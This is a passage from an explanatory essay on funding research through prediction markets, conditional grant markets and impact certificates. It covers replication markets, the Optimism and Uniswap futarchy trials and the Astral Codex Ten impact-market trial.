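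About 65% of the total reduction in the error in prices also came in the first hour of trading, and 90% came within the first week. Traders had just completed the survey, so they probably arrived with opinions and soon acted on them. The later trades were mostly noise. If traders were doing new research to profit, as Hanson hoped, we might expect prices to keep improving.

### Thousands of claims and few traders

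In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced SCORE, a programme to assign confidence scores to about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe the markets they ran for the programme.

The first round had 218 active traders, more than most earlier markets, but the number of claims had grown far more, to 300. The traders made only 1,729 trades, fewer than six per claim, compared with 76 in the earlier projects. The second round covered 200 more claims. By its end, over 1,500 people were eligible to trade, but only about 150 were active.

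The programme planned about 100 replications with new participants and 150 using existing data, so most contracts would never pay anything. Liu and colleagues therefore divided payoffs by each study's chance of selection, as in Chen and colleagues' scheme.

Traders would still have to wait about a year for their money. To keep them interested, Liu and colleagues gave monthly prizes for the survey forecasts, using a scoring method that doesn't require knowing the outcome. The method estimates the outcome from everyone's forecasts, then corrects for how often that estimate is likely to be wrong. Suppose the estimate is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. A forecaster receives four-thirds of the score she would get if the estimate were right, minus one-third of the score she would get if it were wrong. On average, the errors cancel out, and she gets the score she would have received if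 the outcome were known.

This is an elegant way to avoid the delay, but the organisers have to work out the 20% from the same forecasts. If all the forecasters share a mistaken belief, the method may reward them for it. Liu and colleagues found that scores from the survey agreed closely with market prices, although many of the same people probably contributed to both. They published while the programme was still running, so they could report how many people took part, but not whether the prices were accurate.

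### A decision market for choosing replications

In the earlier projects, the organisers had already decided which studies to repeat. In a University of Innsbruck press release on the *Nature* and *Science* replications, Dreber suggested that prediction markets could help scientists use their resources more efficiently. She and her colleagues later tested this by using a market to select the studies.

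Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, began with social science experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018 that had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The team identified 44 suitable papers, found that it could repeat 41, and chose one statistically significant result from each.

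In November 2021, 162 researchers who had a PhD or were working towards one traded on the 41 results for two weeks, with $50 each. They knew beforehand that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between.

The random draw gave every study some chance of selection, as Chen and colleagues recommend, so that traders had an incentive to trade on their true beliefs. A winning share paid one token if the study was one of the 24 at the extremes, and 8.5 tokens if it was one of the two drawn at random, because each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection. As under Wang and Pfeiffer's scheme, traders got no refund for shares in studies that the draw did not select.

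The replications were large, with an average of 1,018 participants, about 3.5 times as many as the originals.

| Studies | Average price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest prices | 87% | 10 |
| 2 chosen at random | not applicable | 0 |
| 12 with the lowest prices | 30% | 4 |

About 83% of the highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-priced, close to what the prices implied. But each group had only 12 studies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98% for the first and from 10% to 65% for the second. Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" because the difference doesn't meet the strict significance threshold they set in advance. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67 between prices and outcomes, since they were repeating the studies that traders felt surest about, but it was 0.51.

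The market would have helped someone trying to find false results. Eight of the 12 lowest-priced studies failed, whereas 12 chosen at random from the 26 would have included five or six failures on average. But a survey would probably have helped almost as much. The same researchers had given estimates before trading, and the average estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with final prices and 0.48 with outcomes. The average squared error, which doesn't reward exaggeration, was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey, and the difference was not significant. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that simple polls could be a practical substitute.

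The traders were not specialists in most of the topics they judged. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their knowledge of the studies at 2.3 on average. Their forecasts were no more accurate for studies they knew more about, which should reassure a funder who worries about finding enough experts. This result also suggests that traders relied on general signs of weak research, such as small samples and surprising claims, rather than knowledge of the subject.

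The results also depended heavily on the definition of success. Under another common test, a study replicates if the new effect is not significantly different from the original one. By that test, only 6 of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 9 of the 12 lowest-priced ones. Small original studies pass more easily because their estimates are so imprecise that few results would contradict them. Traders weren't betting on this test, so it doesn't count against their forecasts, but a funder who wrote the contract carelessly could reward the wrong studies.

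Repeating the studies with the highest and lowest prices tested the market well, but it may not be the best use of money. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that a funder could instead repeat the lowest-priced studies to find mistakes, or those priced near 50%, where a new result would change people's minds most. The highest price in their market was 93%, so people were unlikely to learn much from repeating that study.

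The project shows that researchers will trade under a randomised decision rule, and that their prices can still be informative. The rule's effect on the prices can't be measured from this project, because there was no ordinary prediction market on the same studies for comparison. Unlike grant applicants, the traders also had little reason to care which studies the team repeated. And repeating a study doesn't change whether its result is true, so the traders didn't have to estimate the effect of funding, whereas traders in a grant round would.

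### Predicting the judgement of a panel

Funders also want to know how good researchers are, and they usually ask other experts. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework of 2014, panels graded the research of university departments, and the results helped determine how much public money each university received. Estimates of what the exercise cost ranged from almost £60 million to about £250 million.

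Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, tried to predict the grades that the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework would give 33 chemistry departments. They invited researchers and PhD students from every chemistry department in the country, and 16 people took part, with £30 each to bet. They also tried to open a market on philosophy but recruited no one. The traders bet on which of eight ranges each department's average grade would fall into, on a scale from 0 to 4. Half of the departments had four or fewer traders, and two had none.

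| Forecast | Correlation with grades | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey of the same people | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Grades from the 2008 assessment | 0.84 | 0.79 |

All three forecasts were fairly good, and the market had no clear advantage. The previous assessment, which cost nothing to look up, predicted the grades about as well. The market's forecasts were closer to the actual grades than the survey's, but this was partly luck, because every department's forecast started at 2.75 and many of the weaker departments had few trades and received grades close to that. Cardiff's final forecast was also 2.75, but its actual grade was 3.29.

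Munafo and colleagues suggested that the panels could assess a random selection of departments and use market prices to estimate grades for the rest, which would save much of the cost while giving traders a reason to be honest. They did not recommend replacing the assessment with a market, because they thought universities would object to losing money over a predicted grade and because a market still needs a real outcome to pay out on.

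Even then, traders would profit by predicting the panel's prejudices, as they could with Wang and Pfeiffer's confidential reports. Hanson wanted betting markets to correct such prejudices, but if a panel's verdict determines the payouts, the market can only reproduce them, though at lower cost.

### Computer programs as traders

The DARPA and chemistry markets both had too few traders for the number of questions. Computer programs could make up the shortfall, since they can trade on thousands of claims.

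*Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues, 2021) describes a market in which all the traders are programs. Each program represents a past case with a known answer. It buys contracts only on that answer, and only when the new case is similar enough to its own and the price is low enough. The logarithmic market maker sets the price from these purchases, as it does with human traders.

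They prove that such a market can learn the right answers to any finite set of past cases, provided that identical cases always have the same answer. But this is much easier than predicting the answers to new cases. They also show that when a case is close to the boundary between two answers, the price may go up and down forever. A funder would have the most trouble with these borderline cases, and the market would help least with them.

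Other researchers have trained programs on past replications, and the SCORE programme funded teams to do this alongside its markets. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues saw some progress, but no evidence yet on whether such programs beat markets or surveys. Gordon and colleagues note that p-values were informative in two of these efforts. A program that relies on p-values may help judge published papers, but a grant proposal has no results and therefore no p-value.

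### From finished studies to new proposals

Traders in a replication market judge completed studies. They can see how many people took part, how strong the result was and whether it seems too good to be true. With a grant proposal, they have only the plan and the researchers' past record.

One set of markets more closely resembled the problem a funder faces. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* describes bets on 22 hypotheses about what makes groups innovate, which researchers were going to test in an online game called Boomtown. Traders bet on whether the data would be at least ten times more likely under each hypothesis than if there were no effect. Only 39 people traded, and neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well.

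This result is a reason not to assume that success with published studies will carry over to new ones. But it comes from only one project, and all 22 hypotheses involved the same game, so a single surprise about how people played it could have made many of the forecasts wrong at once. Markets on hypotheses from 22 unrelated projects would be a fairer test.

Success is also much rarer in some kinds of research than in replications, about half of which succeed. In the four pooled projects, 94% of the findings that replicated had a market price of at least 50%, as did 47% of those that didn't. Suppose traders judged proposals equally well, but only 5 in 100 would lead to a breakthrough. About 50 proposals would get a high price, and fewer than 5 of them would produce a breakthrough. The market would usefully eliminate about half the proposals while keeping nearly all the breakthroughs, but the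 funder would still have to choose among the remaining 50.

Replication also doesn't measure how valuable a result is. An obvious finding replicates easily, and a badly designed study can replicate too. For example, Holzmeister and colleagues point out that an experiment can produce the same false result every time if more people drop out of one group than the other. A funder that rewarded high replication prices would favour safe questions, though it might prefer a risky project that would matter a great deal if it worked.

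Delay would also be a bigger problem for grants. Traders in Holzmeister and colleagues' market weren't paid until the last replications finished, nearly two years later, and the value of a grant may not be clear for ten years. Researchers in the replication markets were willing to trade part-time for a couple of weeks for about $50, paid a year or two later, but these markets don't show how much a funder would have to pay people to study proposals closely and wait a decade.

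## Grant rounds decided by conditional markets

Since 2024, a few blockchain organisations have used betting markets to help award grants. Most of the money has gone to software rather than research. But applicants and their supporters could trade, which makes these rounds a harder test than the replication markets.

Many of the organisations are DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which hold a shared fund and let token owners vote on how to spend it. Their members are used to trading online and can write a new rule into their software and try it within months. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) contrasts this with governments, which have historically taken decades or even centuries to change.

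In January 2025, *Futarchy Meets Governance* (Koen, 2025) announced that the Optimism Foundation and the Uniswap Foundation had jointly funded a company called Butter to run trials. The Optimism Foundation supports a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and the Uniswap Foundation supports a program for exchanging tokens. Traders would use play money in Optimism's trial and real money in Uniswap's, and in both they would forecast a measure of success chosen by the funder. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) distinguishes this from markets in which traders forecast the price of an organisation's own token.

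### A measure anyone can look up

Both foundations judged projects by "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets deposited in a project's software. The website DefiLlama publishes the figures daily, so traders can learn the result within months and nobody has to convene a panel.

But deposits are only a proxy outcome, and their dollar value can rise even when nobody deposits anything. Suppose a project holds deposits of 10,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, at $2,000 each. If users withdraw 1,000 ether while the price rises to $2,500, the value of the deposits still grows from $20 million to $22.5 million.

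### Optimism's contest

Optimism wanted to know whether a market would choose better projects than its Grants Council, the committee that normally evaluates applications. The market and the council would each pick five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project would get 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. If both picked the same project, it would get only one grant, and the spare grant would go to a project further down the rankings.

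Traders estimated how much each project's deposits on Optimism's family of networks would grow between 20 March and 12 June 2025 if the project got a grant. They bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low, and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The prices of the two tokens always added to 1, and an UP price of 0.41 stood for growth of $41 million. Every market opened with an estimate of $50 million. Butter chose the winners by their average prices over the final 24 hours, so nobody could win a grant by moving a price for a few minutes.

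Newcomers started with 50 play tokens. After discussing the design with Hanson, Optimism gave more tokens to people who had already taken part in its governance, because in a real market the people who know most would tend to bet more. The best forecasters could earn rewards in OP.

*Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that Optimism removed 4,122 sign-ups, about nine in ten, as suspected bots. The remaining 430 forecasters, most of them new to Optimism's governance, made 5,898 trades, or about 268 per project, compared with 76 per finding in the four replication projects.

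| Project | Market's rank | Forecast growth | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | below 10 |
| Silo | 6 | $41.2 million | 8 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
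| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The two rankings were fairly similar. Seven projects appear in both top tens, though Optimism's own count is six. Two unrelated lists would have shared four or five.

Over the 84 days, the market's five picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Both lists included Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the difference came from the other three projects on each list, mostly from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir Protocol. If the council's scores had been slightly different, most of the market's advantage would have disappeared.

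The market's picks included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer that either method chose. According to Optimism, traders may be more willing than a committee to back risky projects. This is plausible, but three projects are far too few to show it.

### Forecasts that were eight times too high

The growth forecasts for the market's five picks add up to $239 million. According to a reply to Optimism's report, the five projects actually grew by about $31 million in total. A forecast of no growth would have been off by about $31 million, instead of about $208 million. The traders also expected more growth than the projects had estimated.

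Rocket Pool, the market's favourite, ended with no counted deposits. It was trying to get people to deposit its token, rETH, on Optimism's networks, but the market measured deposits in Rocket Pool's own software. Optimism says there was some confusion between the two goals. Anyone who noticed the mismatch could have bought DOWN tokens at 0.41 that would be worth 1 at the end. Too few traders did so to correct the price, and the council ranked Rocket Pool second. A funder could avoid this mistake by asking each applicant, before trading starts, which published number its work should change.

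The high forecasts have several likely explanations. Optimism points out that traders had nothing to lose by exaggerating, and that the $50 million opening estimate may have influenced them. One participant, writing in *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, complained that each trader had a fixed amount of play money for each project. A trader who spotted one bad price therefore couldn't put all her money into correcting it. The scale also seems to have started at zero. If so, a project equally likely to gain or lose $10 million would have a fair price of $5 million, because the loss would count as zero.

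Some traders may also have been confused. Days after trading ended, the leaderboard showed one participant losing 46%, even though she held only bets against projects and every project was below its forecast. The leaderboard was still using the closing market prices instead of the actual deposits. Another participant had to sign six transactions to trade on one project.

If traders had overestimated every project by the same amount, the same five would have won. But most prices hadn't moved far from where they started, so small differences decided the grants. Polynomial came fifth with a price of 0.41237, and Silo came sixth with 0.41201, a gap of about $36,000 in forecast growth. That gap could surely be due to chance, and Hanson has suggested ignoring such gaps.

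Participants could also easily have changed the result deliberately. One, who had started with just 100 play tokens, hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five. Another noticed that project teams could easily coordinate to support their own project. The 24-hour average protects against a brief distortion, but not against a team that keeps buying for a day with free tokens.

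### The council's objections

Some council members thought the comparison was unfair. They said Optimism had given them a list of names without explaining what the projects would do with the money, and some of them had left voting slots blank.

*Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* similarly complains that the contest had the council guess market movements when its real job is to evaluate plans. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to run its usual application process, and that any change was the council's decision. Either way, the market competed against a committee that hadn't used its main advantage, so the result is weak evidence of how a market would compare with a careful review panel. One reply suggested picking projects at random as a better comparison.

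The council's critic also objected to the measure, attributing most of the growth in the contest to price changes. The value of Balancer & Beets' deposits rose in dollars but fell in ether. If the critic was right, a trader who expected ether to rise should have backed projects that already held a lot of it, whatever they planned to do with their grants.

### Whether the grants made a difference

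Traders estimated each project's growth "if they receive 100K OP". There was no second market on its growth without the grant, so a project that would have grown anyway could beat one that needed the money, like project X in the earlier two-price example. One participant felt he was betting on the whole project rather than on what it would do with the grant, and thought this favoured mature, well-known projects, which may need grants least. The market measured growth rather than total deposits, so size alone didn't determine the winners, but a large project gains more dollars than a small one from the same percentage growth.

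Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, a separate study, tried to estimate what the market's grants had achieved. It compared projects just above and below the cut-off, assuming that the outcome of a near-tie, like that between Polynomial and Silo, is almost random. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth. The study's 8,514 observations came from only five projects above the cut-off and 17 below it.

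A more basic problem with this comparison is that four of the five projects just below the line also got grants. The council gave Silo, Extra Finance, Reservoir Protocol and Gyroscope the same amount that each of the five projects above the line received through the market. Unless the council's grants arrived much later, the comparison could have missed the effect even if the grants worked well.

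### Uniswap's real-money market

Optimism hoped that real money would produce better forecasts, though one participant warned that such a contest might count as illegal gambling in Japan. In *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*, the Uniswap Foundation planned to award $900,000 to lending programs on Unichain, Uniswap's own network, with $100,000 awarded through one market and two grants of $400,000 each through a later one. The foundation set aside another $100,000 to subsidise trading. *Apply Now* (Abolfathi, 2025) invited anyone to trade, subject to US legal restrictions.

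The foundation screened the applicants and admitted four: Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus. Each published a plan and estimated its deposits with and without the grant, so traders had more to read than in Optimism's contest. The market ran from 7 to 11 July 2025. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded over $70,000 and that Morpho won. Morpho's deposits then averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% more than expected.

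That expectation appears to have been Morpho's own. Liam, who posted its application, had estimated $185 million with the grant, and $207 million is 11.8% above that. The 11.8% figure therefore shows that Morpho beat its own estimate, but it doesn't show that the traders forecast well.

The application also estimated that Morpho would reach $150 million without the grant. If that was right, the $100,000 grant attracted $57 million in deposits. But applicants had a reason to make the grant look important. If Morpho had underestimated its deposits with and without the grant by the same proportion, it would have reached about $168 million anyway, and the effect would be $39 million. Even that may be too high, because Morpho also had a $500,000 rewards package for its users on Unichain. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) lists a further $250,000 grant for Morpho's lending incentives.

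It isn't clear which decision rule the foundation used. Geer (2025), in *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, said the grant would go to the project with the highest forecast deposits, which would favour projects that were already large. Abolfathi also announced that grants would go to the projects with the highest prices. But Geer later reported that the winner was the project with the greatest difference between its price if funded and its price if not funded.

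The later version is closer to what a funder wants to know, but it is easier to exploit. Suppose project A's prices imply $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it, a difference of $35 million, while a rival's difference is $40 million. A supporter of A can push its unfunded price down to $140 million, which raises A's difference to $45 million and wins it the grant. Her trades on the unfunded price are then refunded, so she risks money on them only if A doesn't win. Chen and colleagues' randomised rule with scaled payoffs would make it costly to distort the unfunded price.

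All the trades together also came to less than the grant, so an applicant could have traded more than everyone else combined and still profited by winning it. Geer called the pilot successful but wanted a simpler system with better protection against biased insiders.

The measure could also reward activity of little value. It included borrowed assets, according to the Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category*. A user who deposits $100, borrows $80 against it and deposits that $80 therefore adds an extra $80 to the total without bringing in new money. Morpho said in its application that its rewards would align with Unichain's aim of encouraging this practice, known as "looping".

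The foundation had scheduled the second market for August 2025, but Walsh's update at the end of September gives results only for the first. It also lists a commitment of $250,000 to Butter, two and a half times the grant the market awarded. Much of that presumably paid for software that other rounds could reuse, but a funder with a small budget would need many rounds to justify the expense.

### Betting on what voters or a jury will decide

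Filecoin, a file-storage network, tried a cheaper approach in November 2024, ahead of a round of retroactive funding, which rewards projects for work they have already done. Gitcoin's *Prediction Markets Meet Public Goods* (2024) describes two sets of play-money markets on Manifold, meant to help the voters who would divide the money. Traders bet on which projects would end up in the top 10% by funding in one set, and in the bottom 10% in the other. The markets covered only some of the projects, mainly new and little-known ones, and voters were free to ignore the prices.

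These were ordinary prediction markets on the voters' decisions, like the markets on the grades of chemistry departments. But the voters could see the prices while voting. If they gave more money to a project because traders expected it to do well, they would help make the forecast true. Even an accurate market would not have shown that traders could recognise good work.

Few people traded. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that traders expressed a clear opinion on only four projects in the top-10% market, and were right about two. Many prices didn't move even after Filecoin announced the results, when anyone could have made a certain profit in play money. The organisers split 200 FIL, Filecoin's currency, equally among the five best traders. One of them had made 4,242 in play money and another only 75, so the prize gave traders little reason to keep trading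 once they expected to be in the top five.

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a more ambitious system for paying the developers of open-source software that Ethereum relies on. Traders, many of them computer programs, bet on how much credit a jury would give each piece of software, and the money is divided in proportion to the prices. The plan was to distribute $350,000 this way through a Gitcoin grant round. This avoids the problem Optimism had with Polynomial and Silo, because a tiny difference in price has only a tiny effect on how much money each project receives.

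The jury would evaluate only some of the software, and many bets would count only if the jury evaluated the software they were about. Yeung and colleagues show that this needn't bias the prices if the jury chooses at random. But they also want the jury to look at software with volatile prices, and to let people pay for an evaluation. A trader would be most likely to pay when she expected the result to favour her bets, so an evaluation would be evidence about the score before the result was known, which would bring back decision selection bias.

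### A simulation for organisations that fund science

Some DAOs fund research. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) studied voting at 13 of them. It also ran a retrospective simulation of ten proposals at one organisation, VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, and reported "full directional alignment" between the past decisions and those that futarchy would have made. Because nobody traded, this is not strong evidence of how real markets would decide.

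For each proposal, the researchers chose a measure of success and compared its actual value after the proposal passed with their own estimate of its value had the proposal failed. Futarchy would supposedly have chosen the option with the higher value.

| Proposal | Value if passed | Value if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Create 10% more tokens to raise money | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Fund a company called Fission Pharma | 1 (company launched) | 0 |
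| Set up formal elections for stewards | 0.8 on an index | 0.3 |
| Fund a company called HDAX Therapeutics | $3.2 million and milestones met | 0 |

The method made agreement almost inevitable. Since the first number had to come from a real outcome, the simulation could hardly include proposals that members had rejected. For approved proposals, passing scored higher whenever the project had achieved more than a baseline that was often zero. Real traders would have had to predict these outcomes before knowing which projects would succeed. Members approved Fission Pharma with only 51.6% of the vote, which suggests that the answer was far from obvious at the time.

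The study describes its low estimates for failure as conservative, but they make passing look better and so favour agreement. Changing those estimates by 20% made no difference, because the estimates of zero stayed at zero and raising $0.5 million to $0.6 million still left it far below $4 million. The study acknowledges that its results don't validate real markets and discloses that its two authors have investments in VitaDAO.

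The voting data are more useful, because they suggest how many people might trade. VitaDAO averaged about 40 votes per proposal, and several other organisations averaged between 10 and 18. In one AthenaDAO vote, six of roughly 470 token holders took part. The study recommends starting with live markets on a few grants, open for three to ten days, with the measure, deadline and judge fixed before trading begins. It also suggests that insiders with confidential information either not trade or disclose their bets in advance. Where only six people vote, that rule could exclude most of the likely traders.

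Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a live attempt to choose research projects with conditional markets, in a mentorship programme for students.

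## Markets in shares of a project's later reward

In the grant rounds described so far, traders bet on projects and the funder paid for the work. When investors buy shares in a project's later reward, they act as forecasters and also pay for the work. If the project fails, they bear the whole loss.

### A $10,000 project

Suppose a study costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of producing a result that earns $50,000 from the funder. Otherwise the funder pays nothing. The average reward is $15,000, but investors have to wait for it and will probably lose everything, so they will pay less than $15,000 for all the shares. If they require an expected return of 25%, the shares are worth $15,000 ÷ 1.25 = $12,000 in total. The researcher can raise $10,000 by selling 83% of them. If the study succeeds, the investors collect about $41,700 and she collects about $8,300.

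| Return investors require | Value of all the shares | What the researcher must sell |
|---|---|---|
| none | $15,000 | 67% |
| 25% | $12,000 | 83% |
| 50% | $10,000 | everything |
| 100% | $7,500 | she can't raise enough |

A delay in paying the reward greatly reduces investors' annual return. At a price of $10,000 for all the shares, their expected return of 50% is about 22% a year if the funder pays after two years, but 4% a year if it pays after ten.

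The share price is a forecast of the funder's verdict, but it is harder to interpret than a prediction market price because it also depends on the size of the possible reward and the return investors require. If they require a return of 25%, a value of $12,000 could mean a 30% chance of $50,000 or a 60% chance of $25,000. If they require 50%, the same value implies a 36% chance of $50,000.

The funder pays an average of $15,000 for work that costs $10,000, so the scheme makes sense only if investors choose better than the funder would. If 30% of the funder's own choices would succeed, each success would cost it about $33,000 in grants. If only 15% would, each success would cost about $67,000, and paying investors $50,000 would be cheaper. The break-even rate is 20%, ignoring the staff time that the funder saves by using investors.

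*Impact Markets*, a 2022 post on Scott Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, makes the same argument about malaria charities. It also points out that when everyone can see a project is good, investors add nothing, and the profit goes to whoever buys the shares first. Letting the founder keep the profit would reward people for starting good projects, but it could mean paying some of them ten times as much for work they would have done anyway.

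### From certificates to retroactive funding

The idea of an impact certificate comes from Paul Christiano's *Certificates of impact* (2014). Anyone who did something good could issue a certificate for it by adding a line to an article or press release, and then sell the certificate. According to EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, the buyer could claim credit for the project's impact. Christiano wanted to give altruists a simple way to coordinate with people whose priorities differ from their own, as prices do for businesses.

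Credit for a project is hard to transfer. A biologist who cures malaria can sell the certificate, but the buyer won't be offered the academic posts that the cure would earn the biologist. *Impact Markets* suggests that founders could sell only the credit for funding the work. If investors mainly want the later reward, the difficulty of transferring credit hardly matters, as long as the funder giving the reward knows whom to pay.

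Optimism, the blockchain network that later ran the futarchy contest, has paid for past work on a much larger scale. It calls this retroactive public goods funding, where public goods are things anyone can use, such as free software. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million, with another $1.3 billion reserved for later rounds. Selected voters known as badgeholders divide the money among projects. Without investors, this works like a prize, and a project still has to find money to get started.

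If a laboratory needs a $10,000 instrument but sells only $8,000 of shares, it can't buy the instrument and the early buyers have paid for nothing. An assurance contract avoids this by binding buyers only once their commitments total $10,000. Plans to expand a project can also put investors off. In an example from *Impact Markets*, a charity raises $1 million for a malaria project in Senegal that produces $5 million of benefits, then sells $9 million more of the same shares for a wider project that achieves nothing. The first investors own a tenth of the shares and get back $500,000, half of what they paid, although the project they chose succeeded. The charity should therefore sell separate shares in each stage.

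The size of the promised reward matters too. If a funder sets aside $1 million and investors buy $10 million of shares, the investors will lose 90% of their money on average, however good the projects are.

### The mini-grants trial

In March 2023, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and the play-money betting site Manifold started a small trial with real money. They promised at least $20,000 in rewards for projects related to forecasting, and investors funded 18 of them. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy all its shares at the median valuation.

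At those prices, investors lost money on 17 of the 18 projects. The organisers then raised their offers for two they especially liked, a student forecasting tournament called OPTIC and a betting calculator called Manifolio, which brought the number of profitable projects to three.

| Project | Investors paid | Investors were due |
|---|---|---|
| University classes on reasoning and effective charity | $300 | $7,500 |
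| OPTIC (one investor's stake) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| Study of long-range forecasting | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Investors spent $33,220. The judges valued the projects at $21,125, and the two higher offers raised the total to $31,125. Some founders had kept shares and were due part of that money, including over $4,300 for the founders of OPTIC and Manifolio. Investors as a group therefore lost at least $6,400, or about a fifth of what they spent.

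Their prices were also poor forecasts, implying that the 18 projects were worth about $45,000, more than double the judges' total. Alexander thought it "pretty damning" that he and his co-organiser disagreed with the investors' choices. The project that raised the most, about $8,000, was a subsidy for markets on the betting site Polymarket, and the judges struggled to see why it was useful. But a relative of its founder put up 93% of that money, so the total is weak evidence of what outside investors thought. Excluding the relative's money, investors spent about $26,000 in total.

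Investors also missed a good project. Nobody bought shares in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder wanted a valuation of $20,000. He paid for it himself, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the best in the round. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs. The founder of the university classes made the opposite mistake by selling all his shares for $300, so the whole reward went to his investor.

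The judges still had to make predictions, though the scheme is meant to spare funders from doing so. The classes attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten. Alexander estimated that the classes might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to careers in charity or gave away a tenth of their income. Most judges valued the classes at between $5,000 and $10,000. One reader was amused that judges from the intellectual movement whose ideas were being taught had valued the classes so highly.

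The judges disagreed even more about an unfinished project to fund investigative journalism in India. One valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the others gave all 18 projects combined, but the median valuation was $1,000. The organisers let its owners choose between $1,000 immediately and a later valuation of up to $10,000.

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10 because, although it had worked and nobody had felt cheated, its task was easy. Austin Chen of Manifold gave it 6. Chen concluded that one organisation that selects carefully, like the start-up investor Y Combinator, may do better than a competitive marketplace for early-stage projects. He also thought the trial might have excluded good investors by admitting only accredited ones, roughly people US regulators consider wealthy enough to make risky private investments. With 18 projects, one buyer and six months to show results,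 the trial can't settle whether investors could pick projects better than the judges would have, but it gave no sign that they could.

### Later rounds

Alexander's next attempt, in 2024, addressed the lack of buyers. Five funders, which together gave away $5 million to $33 million a year, agreed to consider buying the certificates of successful projects. Manifund, a funding site that Manifold's team created to run such markets, lists 86 projects in that round. Its other impact-market rounds include one with 79 projects and an essay contest with nine.

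The blog's 2025 round appears to have gone back to ordinary grants. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that it funded 42 of 654 applicants, and Manifund lists it separately from its impact-market rounds. Retroactive funding without investors has lasted better. By the time Briman and colleagues published their analysis, Optimism had reached its fifth and sixth rounds and was testing a version in which badgeholders vote on how to measure success instead of on projects.

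### Paying for success but not for harm

Suppose the $10,000 study still has a 30% chance of earning $50,000, but also has a 20% chance of doing $200,000 worth of harm. On average it does $25,000 more harm than good, even before counting its cost. Investors will still pay $12,000 for the shares, because the shares are worth nothing whether the study does harm or fails harmlessly.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post, argues that investors can profit from a project even if they all agree that it's a bad idea, because they don't pay for any harm it does. An ordinary grantee doesn't pay for harm either, but a funder who expects a project to do more harm than good can refuse the grant. The post's examples of dangerous work include experiments in virology and machine learning. It credits Ryan Carey with probably being the first to notice the problem.

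The simplest remedy is for the funder to pay no more than the project seemed to be worth before it started. The harmful study would then earn nothing, even if it went well. The post gives two reasons to doubt that this would work reliably. A funder who knows that a project succeeded tends to underestimate how risky it was. The share price also depends on the most generous buyer, so one funder who ignores the limit can keep the price high even if all the others follow it. Ordinary grants have a similar problem, since a project needs only one funder, but a grant funder can't be swayed by a lucky result.

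Betting against the shares doesn't help. Someone who correctly believes the project is harmful might promise to deliver all the shares later in exchange for $12,000 today, but she will have to buy them for an average of $15,000, so she loses $3,000 on average.

A commenter on the post suggested requiring investors to leave a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of more than $12,500 would make the study unprofitable. But the same deposit would also stop an equally promising study that had a 20% chance of doing only $1,000 of harm. Fines proportional to the harm would be fairer, though someone would have to decide beforehand how large a deposit each project needs.

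Compulsory insurance is a better version of this idea. The researcher would buy a policy that pays for any harm, as later assessed by a trusted panel, and insurers would forecast that harm to set the price. Insuring the dangerous study would cost at least $40,000, which would stop it, while insuring the milder one would cost little more than $200. But she would have to buy the policy before starting, when she may not yet plan to sell any shares. And no insurer could pay for an accidental pandemic, the kind of harm that most worries the critics.

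A team that had already built a small marketplace replied that prizes have always had this flaw but haven't regularly caused catastrophes. The team could also remove any project from its site. This answer seems reasonable for most research, where the worst likely result is that investors lose their money. For research that could do serious damage, somebody would have to screen projects before investors could buy shares.

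### Judges who game the vote

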